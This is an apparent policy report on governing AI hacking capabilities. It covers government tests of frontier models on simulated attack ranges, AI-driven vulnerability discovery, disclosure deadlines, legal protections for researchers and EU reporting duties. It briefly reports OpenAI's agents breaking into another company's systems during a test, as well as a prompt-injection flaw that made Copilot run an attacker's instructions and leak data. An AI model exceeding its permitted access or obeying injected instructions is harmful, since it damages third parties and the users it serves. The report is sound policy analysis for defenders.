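# Governing AI Cyber Capabilities: Disclosure Duties, Government Notification and Export Controls

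## What can AI do in hacking, and where can policy intervene?

AI models can now find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, and carry an intrusion through dozens of steps without a person guiding each one. Governments and AI developers have responded with rules. Some cover how to handle a newly found flaw. Others require or invite developers to tell a government about a model before release, or about an incident afterwards. Others limit who may use a model and which countries may receive it. Many of these rules borrow from older practices developed for human researchers, who found flaws a few at a time, and for exporters of physical goods.

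### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use to make it do something it should not. Large programs contain many, mostly mistakes that programmers made years ago and nobody noticed. A vulnerability does no harm until someone finds it. Once found, it is called a zero-day if no fix exists yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. The finder may then write an exploit, which is code or a method that makes practical use of the vulnerability. This is often harder than finding the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes skill and sometimes requires combining several flaws.

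A criminal who finds a flaw uses the exploit or sells it. A researcher who follows the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure tells the maintainer first, allows time for a fix, and publishes afterwards. The maintainer is the person or group responsible for the software, often an unpaid volunteer in open-source projects. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the date the finder may publish. If all goes well, the maintainer confirms the flaw and issues an update within that window. The flaw also receives a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a unique number.

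Even then, the browser update protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in 2025 that system owners were already racing attackers at this stage. It forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack the latest fixes.

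OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model carried out both early stages, discovery and exploit development. The company was testing its Astra model on 20 serious, already public flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the maintainers. The later stages still depend on other people, since a maintainer has to check the report and users have to update.

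### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

Until the defender reports the flaw, an attacker and a defender do the same work. Both need to find the flaw, and a defender often writes an exploit too, because a working exploit proves to a sceptical maintainer that the problem is real. The New Zealand NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* states that efficient discovery of vulnerabilities is useful to software developers, but that malicious actors can use the same discoveries at greater speed and scale. This is usually called dual use, and it means that a developer cannot remove the dangerous ability from a model and keep the useful one. A model can refuse suspicious requests, but some of those will come from defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

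It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders benefit because a fix removes a flaw for every attacker at once, and because a company can run a model over its own code before anyone else sees it. There are signs that this is happening. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said in early November 2026 that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, as the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But defenders have to look after every machine, because an attacker needs only one that has been neglected. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, expects AI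 to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, rules that give defenders even a few months' head start could help them considerably.

### What the tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Its harder tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a long series of steps across many machines.

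In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that goes from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

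The range was an easy target in several respects. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker must first gain. No defenders were watching, the network lacked defensive tools that real ones often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

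A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be partly due to chance. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to solve. Mythos Preview's ability grew while its name stayed the same, which matters for anyone drafting a rule that applies when a developer releases a new model.

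AISI also estimated how quickly models are improving. It estimated how long human experts need for each of a set of narrow hacking tasks, then calculated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase in a year instead of a little under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. These estimates are uncertain, though. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process per task, so the results understate what an attacker willing to run the model for longer could achieve.

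OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a different kind of evidence because it is a developer's judgement of its own product. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with added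 protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI based the rating on a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit writing, strong results on the newer set of V8 flaws, and sessions in which experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown vulnerabilities in both and built working exploits from them. These results are impressive, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and drew the conclusion. The definition also refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert sessions OpenAI described covered two.

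*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, provides some outside confirmation. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. It took five months to build, follows many defensive best practices, and has no weak path deliberately left for a model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in each of its 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs and succeeded in every one, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both models.

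*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out AISI's many qualifications to its results. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked recent updates, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated company was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Some of these gaps made the task easier, so the results do not measure how often the models would succeed against a well-run bank. But AISI also noted that the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering them.

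### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a model plan and run an intrusion. Such software was originally meant to help security teams test their own defences. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

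According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the frameworks gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But compared with a human working without them, the frameworks were faster, searched more exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency doubts that this will last. Martin quotes its judgement that standard good practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

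Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if the autumn's attackers were mostly exploiting old, neglected weaknesses rather than newly found ones. Horne's warning is consistent with this explanation, since he expected more incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find long-tolerated flaws at scale.

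According to the NCSC, attackers used cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access, whereas the test results above come from the most advanced models of two American companies. This could mean that limits on frontier models miss the real problem, or that the limits are working, since the absence of novel attacks is also what one would expect if criminals had not gained access to the strongest models. The NCSC's account is not enough to determine which is right, and the most skilled attackers are the least likely to appear in it.

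### Holding the weights, using a service, downloading a model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Whoever holds the weights has full control of the model and can switch off its safeguards, so governments worry more about stolen weights than misused accounts. Because the developer can run a model before releasing it, the model can also do damage before any customer uses it, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

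Most people have only hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider sees each request and can refuse it, look for suspicious patterns or close the account, but none of these checks is complete. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and on monitoring to catch the rest. Resellers weaken these checks because they stand between the provider and the real customer. A provider also sees only its own traffic. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argued that Anthropic's data on the misuse of its models probably understates what sophisticated attackers do, because they may deliberately choose open models or other providers to escape monitoring.

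The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. This lets defenders examine their own confidential code without sending it to an outside company. But no provider monitors how the model is used, users can train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap held for hacking, which is uncertain, an open-weight model would match the ability Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 between August and December of that year, and match GPT-6 Astra between January and May 2027. Limits on hosted access would then delay the wider spread of such abilities by roughly four to eight months.

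### Where a rule can take hold

A government or developer can intervene at five points between a model's training and its use in an attack.

1. Before release, the instrument is pre-release notification, under which a developer tells a government about a model, or lets it test one, before making the model available.
2. On the question of who gets access, it is vetting, which reserves a model's strongest hacking functions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
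3. For the flaws that a model finds, it is a disclosure rule, which settles whom the finder must tell, in what order, and how long the disclosure window lasts.
4. After an incident, it is a reporting duty, which obliges a developer to tell the authorities what its system did and how.
5. At the border, it is an export control, which requires a licence before a company sends weights abroad or, on some readings of the law, serves a foreign customer remotely; the US government turned this instrument on AI models in June 2026.

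How far each of these measures reaches depends on whether people can download the model or only use it through the provider. Vetting works only while the weights stay with the provider. For open-weight models, pre-release notification may be the last chance to act on the model itself. Disclosure rules apply whatever tool was used to find the flaw, but only honest finders obey them. A reporting duty achieves little where the developer cannot see how people use its model.

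Pre-release notification also requires a way to measure how dangerous a model is, and such measures quickly become outdated. The US executive order of June 2026 labels a model a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. To apply any such threshold, a government's testers need tasks hard enough to distinguish the models above it from those below. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and, as its chief executive admitted, expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Testing a model can be quick. Constantin reports that AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch.

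None of the five instruments directly covers the last stage in the life of a flaw, installing the fix. The organisations that run the systems are responsible for that, and any legal duty to do it comes from separate security laws.

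## How should vulnerabilities found by AI be disclosed?

Coordinated disclosure is mostly a custom. Some laws require companies to report certain flaws to a government, but finders generally decide how long to keep a flaw from the public. AI developers now make that decision for thousands of flaws at a time, under policies they wrote and can change.

### Why finders set a deadline

Project Zero, a team of Google researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, makes its reports public after a fixed period. When the team finds a flaw, it sends the maintainer a detailed technical description and says when the report will be published. The researchers often suggest a fix and check the maintainer's version, because a first attempt sometimes leaves part of the flaw in place or creates a new one.

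Google Project Zero (2019) justified the deadline by its researchers' earlier experience. For more than a decade they had let the maintainer choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Such delays are harmful because attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws.

Maintainers have mostly met the deadline. Between February 2015, when Google's team began to allow short extensions, and July 2025, the team handled 1,927 flaws under a 90-day limit. Maintainers fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a two-week extension. The team published the remaining 60 (3%) without a fix. It also found that one company was responding 40% faster than before and that another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. However, Google had no comparison group, and software companies had other reasons to improve over those years,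 so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

Users also need time to install a fix before attackers can read how the flaw works. Willis (2021) announced Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which added a 30-day wait for this purpose. A maintainer has 90 days to release a fix, and if it arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. For a flaw fixed on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If no fix appears, the team publishes on day 90, unless the maintainer has promised one within the next 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer has 7 days instead of 90. Google has extended its deadlines further in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processor design.

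In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began announcing vulnerability reports within about a week of sending them to the maintainer. It publishes the maintainer's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that fixes are often slow to pass from one company to another. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver promptly, while the phone makers that use the driver take months to pass the fix on. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask for it. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the extra pressure but worried that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He added that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

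The practice also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding flaws, and has continued past its trial year. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Google was therefore still allowing 90 days after Anthropic had decided to allow far fewer.

### Thousands of findings, few patches

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the results. These were the figures on 2 November 2026, with the shares worked out from them:

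| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
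| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Six firms engaged by Anthropic reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report. This human step is the slowest part of the process. Some maintainers have asked to receive findings without it, and those findings make up part of the 3,225 direct reports.

The 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix. Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look serious, so a smaller share of the remaining 31,590 candidates may be real. A real flaw can also be less serious than the model rated it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its early-access programme for selected defenders, covered 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4%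 as high or critical.

The 12.4% figure probably understates the share of real flaws that maintainers fix. Anthropic sent some of the reports only days before the count, so maintainers had barely had time to read them. Some of the direct reports are probably false alarms that need no patch. Maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself, so it probably misses some. A better measure would be the share of reports sent in one month that had a fix 90 days later. Still, the figure is low partly because maintainers are short of time. Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

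Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent him five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

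The one-in-five and 94.2% figures measure different things. In Stenberg's report, "confirmed" meant confirmed by the model itself, whereas the 94.2% comes from human reviewers. Curl was also an unusually hard target, since other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the preceding months. Five findings are too few to support the "80% invalid rate at scale" that the September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, drew from them.

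A larger batch arrived in November, after curl had enrolled in Anthropic's free scanning service. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a single email contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. His team accepted five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 (91%) were real defects, close to the outside firms' figure. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which defects count as vulnerabilities, and curl had also recently raised its threshold for what counts as one.

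However, ignoring the scanner would be a mistake for curl. In September an Anthropic researcher had used it to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst in curl for a long time, though he thought a successful attack was unlikely. The team rated it "high", a rating it had given to only two other flaws since 2021.

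### A public record of secret findings

Outsiders cannot normally check what a finder does with a secret flaw. Anthropic partly addresses this by keeping a public ledger of hashes. A hash function turns any document into a short, fixed-length string. Changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the document. Anthropic can therefore publish the string while the flaw is still secret and the document later.

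Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the company records and discloses vulnerabilities. The company writes up each finding in a standard format that includes the project, the flaw's location, severity ratings and instructions for reproducing it. It then computes a hash of the document using SHA-3-512, a public method, and lists the hash in the ledger. After telling the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings and date of discovery to the entry. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw, and releases the document. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

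A match proves that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since listing its hash, for example to make an early guess look better. It does not prove when Anthropic made the finding, because the date beside each entry comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Only someone who saved an old copy of the ledger could check that date. The ledger also does not show whether Anthropic left any findings out.

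More practically, the ledger lets outsiders check whether Anthropic meets its own deadlines. Garrity did so for the security company VulnCheck in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* in June 2026. He found ten entries that had passed the 90-day limit with no details published, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He also complained that Anthropic gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them, and that the ledger omitted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already publicised. By November, the dashboard included that flaw and many others.

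### Anthropic's shorter windows

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new disclosure deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for both. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if the flaw is being exploited. If the maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the window closes. These deadlines are targets, and Anthropic reserves the right to depart from them.

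When a fix appears in time, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45 under the old policy. Both versions also call for sharing details "after a patch is released", which Garrity thought contradicted the waiting period. The most sensible reading is that Anthropic may announce the flaw when the fix comes out, so that users know to install it, and publish the full analysis later.

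Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027 and the maintainer releases a fix on 20 January. Under the old rules, full details would come out 45 days after the fix, on 6 March. Under the new rules, they would come out after 30 days, on 19 February. The table also shows what would happen if the maintainer never produced a fix or asked for an extension.

| Policy | Full details if fixed on 20 January | Publication if never fixed |
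|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, old rules | 6 March | 4 April |
| Anthropic, new rules | 19 February | 3 February |
| Google Project Zero | 19 February | 4 April |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date |

For a flaw that the maintainer fixes quickly, the change brings publication forward by 15 days and matches Google's practice. The change matters more for a flaw that stays unfixed, which becomes public 60 days earlier than before. An extension would move that date from 3 February to 17 February. The deadline also depends on severity, and Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating if the two disagree. A maintainer who rates the flaw medium therefore gets 45 days and keeps it private until 18 February.

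OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable. A security engineer checks every report before it goes out, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if, among other reasons, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer has not acted diligently. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends the lack of a timetable as friendly to developers, because AI will find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to fix properly. But the policy is close to the arrangement Google's researchers abandoned because fixes took too long. It also gives outsiders no date to check OpenAI's conduct against.

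The two companies also differ in how they handle undisclosed flaws in other people's products. OpenAI checks whether it uses the affected software and, if so, alerts its own teams. At Google, normally only Project Zero's members and a few engineers working with them can read a report of such a flaw before publication. OpenAI's approach protects its own users sooner, but it gives the company an advantage over everyone else who runs the software.

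### Would shorter windows protect users?

The main argument for a shorter disclosure window is that if one AI model can find a flaw, another can too. Some evidence supports this. Garrity reports that the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. He also noticed ledger entries where the fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because somebody else had found the flaw first. Anthropic's own searches overlap so much that in November it lowered its count of reported flaws after finding many duplicates.

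But the overlap is far from complete. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that after Mythos found one flaw in curl, a community effort found 18 more, including one that had been in the code since March 2001. If a strong model can miss 18 flaws in a program, an attacker with a similar model could easily miss the one Anthropic has just reported. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often two AI searches find the same flaw, and the case for 30 days rather than 90 depends heavily on that number.

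The disclosure window opens only when the maintainer receives the report. In May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidates and had reported 1,596 of them, which left about 21,400 unreported. By November the unreported candidates had grown to about 32,900, though that count includes findings from other Claude models. Many of these will turn out to be wrong or trivial, but the real flaws among them have no deadline. Meanwhile, the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports an AISI estimate that leading open-weight models had come within four or five months of closed ones in hacking. If a flaw waits half a year for a reviewer, anyone with a downloaded model could therefore find it before its maintainer has heard of it. Cutting 60 days from the window would not get that flaw reported any sooner.

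Shorter disclosure windows also mean that more flaws become public without a fix. Google has argued that this does little harm because it happens rarely and because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of skilled work. Both reasons are weaker now. Models such as OpenAI's Astra can write exploits for difficult targets, and many more flaws could become public unfixed. On 2 November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports had no known patch. Even if maintainers fixed nine in ten of those before the deadline, about 450 would be published without a fix, compared with 60 from Google's Project Zero in more than ten years.

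It is doubtful that maintainers can work faster. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than one every five days. Stenberg had already announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the project would stop paying for reports at the end of January, to discourage bad ones. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes the relief that followed and says that several other projects also paused reports. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. Under Anthropic's new policy, a high-severity flaw reported on 1 July would have been due for publication on the 31st, before the team came back.

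On 26 October curl went further and asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers a little more time, but the team was close to the limit of what it could handle and hoped that others would help to assess and fix the flaws. For more than 90% of the submissions it receives, curl's disclosure window is therefore zero days, shorter than any of the AI developers propose. This also creates a tension in OpenAI's policy, which is to avoid public trackers by default but generally follow the maintainer's procedure.

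Thirty days can be enough to fix a serious flaw, as curl has shown. Anthropic reported the upload flaw on 15 September, and curl released the fix 29 days later, on 14 October. To release it in time, the team cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. But curl is an experienced project with a full-time lead developer, and many projects lack those advantages. Anthropic says that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos take two weeks on average to patch. That average dates from May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported, so it leaves out the slower fixes.

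Among other measures to ease the load on maintainers, Anthropic promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a rate that its maintainers can sustain. This pacing helps each maintainer, but the flaws still in the queue stay unfixed for longer. One company also can't do much to reduce the total volume, because others would keep maintainers busy even if Anthropic slowed down. The September *Policy Pulse* cites a forecast of about 66,000 new CVE records in 2026 and a GitHub official's estimate that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume. In one engagement, the security company Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, according to the August issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

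Finders can also send a proposed fix with the report. Anthropic does this where it can, and Stenberg advises all finders to do so. In the November batch, a few of the fixes were almost exactly right, but more often his team had to read a very long report and write its own fix. Eleven of the 41 real defects were still unfixed when he wrote about them. A proposed fix saves some work, but the maintainer still has to understand the problem and check that the change doesn't break something else.

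Anthropic has given $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, and works with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports. The policy analyst Melissa Hathaway calls for a much larger effort, in which governments and companies would coordinate patching on a large scale and invest steadily in automated repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract in which she makes this proposal.

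A 30-day window seems reasonable for serious flaws in projects that have people available to fix them. In other cases, it mostly changes when an unfixed flaw becomes public. For volunteer projects, the extensions and Anthropic's willingness to hold back a report until somebody can deal with it will matter a great deal.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers usually don't need permission to study published source code on their own computers. Testing someone else's live service is riskier, because laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act punish unauthorised access and can apply even to researchers with good intentions. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. It covers open-source software, but covers closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to do the research.

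Companies can reduce the risk with a safe harbour, a public promise that they regard good-faith research on their systems as authorised. On 15 July 2026, five agencies recommended this in joint guidance to software makers: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's NCSC, its Dutch counterpart and Japan's JPCERT/CC. As the July *Policy Pulse* reports, the agencies also advised companies to publish a contact for reports in a standard place, answer within two or three business days, and drop confidentiality terms that would stop a researcher from ever publishing. They recommended a CVE record even for flaws a company finds itself.

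The guidance is voluntary and does not change the law. A safe harbour covers only what the company has the right to permit. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, applies to the company's own systems but not to those its suppliers run, even under an Anthropic web address. A company can also attach conditions to its safe harbour. In rules from 2024, OpenAI withheld it from anyone who used threats or extortion when reporting a flaw.

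Changing the law has been slower. In July the British government said that a defence for researchers belonged in a planned National Security Bill, which it had not yet published. Members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed an amendment to another bill that would require the government to report within a year on whether such a defence was needed. The committee had not reached the amendment by 3 September. In the United States, copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on software, and the exemption for good-faith security research lasts only three years at a time. Four groups of petitioners asked for its renewal in 2026.

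These protections matter more when AI lets many more people find flaws. A volunteer who finds a flaw with a cheap model has no legal department and may not report it if doing so could bring a legal threat.

### Flaws in the AI models themselves

AI products contain ordinary software flaws, and the usual disclosure process works for those if the company has a way to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 96 of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI (36%) had no mechanism for disclosing a vulnerability. Some may have added one since, but the joint guidance of July 2026 still recommended that software makers take this basic step.

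Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to fit into the process. A user might jailbreak a model, or an attacker might use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page that the model then follows. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded such safety problems from its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* now accepts reports of serious misuse and safety risks even when they do not count as security vulnerabilities. One example is a prompt injection that reliably takes over a user's AI agent or makes it leak data.

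A case from August 2026 shows that coordinated disclosure can work for some of these flaws. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that one click on a link could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant run an attacker's instructions, leak data from connected services and store false information in its memory. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE record and fixed it on its own servers on 18 August, the day Varonis published. The August *Policy Pulse* notes that reproducing such a flaw requires details that ordinary report forms rarely cover, such as the exact prompts, the permissions the user had granted and the changes to the assistant's memory.

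Because Microsoft made the fix on its servers, users had nothing to install, and a 30-day wait before publication would have served little purpose. Other behavioural flaws may have no complete fix. A developer can train a model to refuse one trick, but a slightly different one may still work. A 90-day deadline can then pressure the developer without producing a repair, and publication would give everyone the method.

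Open-weight models add a further difficulty because old copies remain in use after the developer releases a corrected version. People who run ordinary software are usually the ones at risk from its flaws, so they have a reason to install the fix. But if a flaw lets users bypass a model's refusals, some of the people running the model will want to keep the flaw.

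## When must a vulnerability be reported to a government, and what may the government do with it?

Governments also want to know about newly found flaws. An agency that defends networks can use a report to warn other users before a fix exists, while an intelligence agency can use it to break into systems that still have the flaw. The European Union and China require companies to report flaws in the products they sell. The United States has no such general requirement, but it has a process for deciding what to do with flaws its own agencies know about.

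| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers | Vendors | Federal agencies |
| Trigger | Evidence that an attacker has used the flaw | The vendor learns of the flaw | An agency holds a flaw that the vendor does not know about |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | As soon as practicable |
| First recipient | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Industry ministry | Secretariat of an interagency board |
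| Legal basis | EU regulation | Ministry regulations | White House policy |

### The EU's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost any hardware or software that connects to a network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers, including those based outside the EU, must report both "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. These duties also cover products sold years ago. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission.

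The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It files all three on a platform run by ENISA. The reports normally go to ENISA and to the official computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. That team forwards them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. According to TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 64 of the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

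The deadlines run from when the manufacturer "becomes aware". Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw. Suppose a customer tells a router maker on the afternoon of Friday 2 October 2026 that someone has broken into the customer's network. By 18:00 the maker's engineers are reasonably certain that the intruder used a flaw in the router, so the deadlines run from then, and the weekend counts.

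| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Friday 2 October, 18:00 | The manufacturer becomes aware |
| Saturday 3 October, 18:00 | Early warning due |
| Monday 5 October, 18:00 | Fuller notification due |
| Thursday 8 October | The manufacturer releases a fix (assumed) |
| Thursday 22 October | Final report due |

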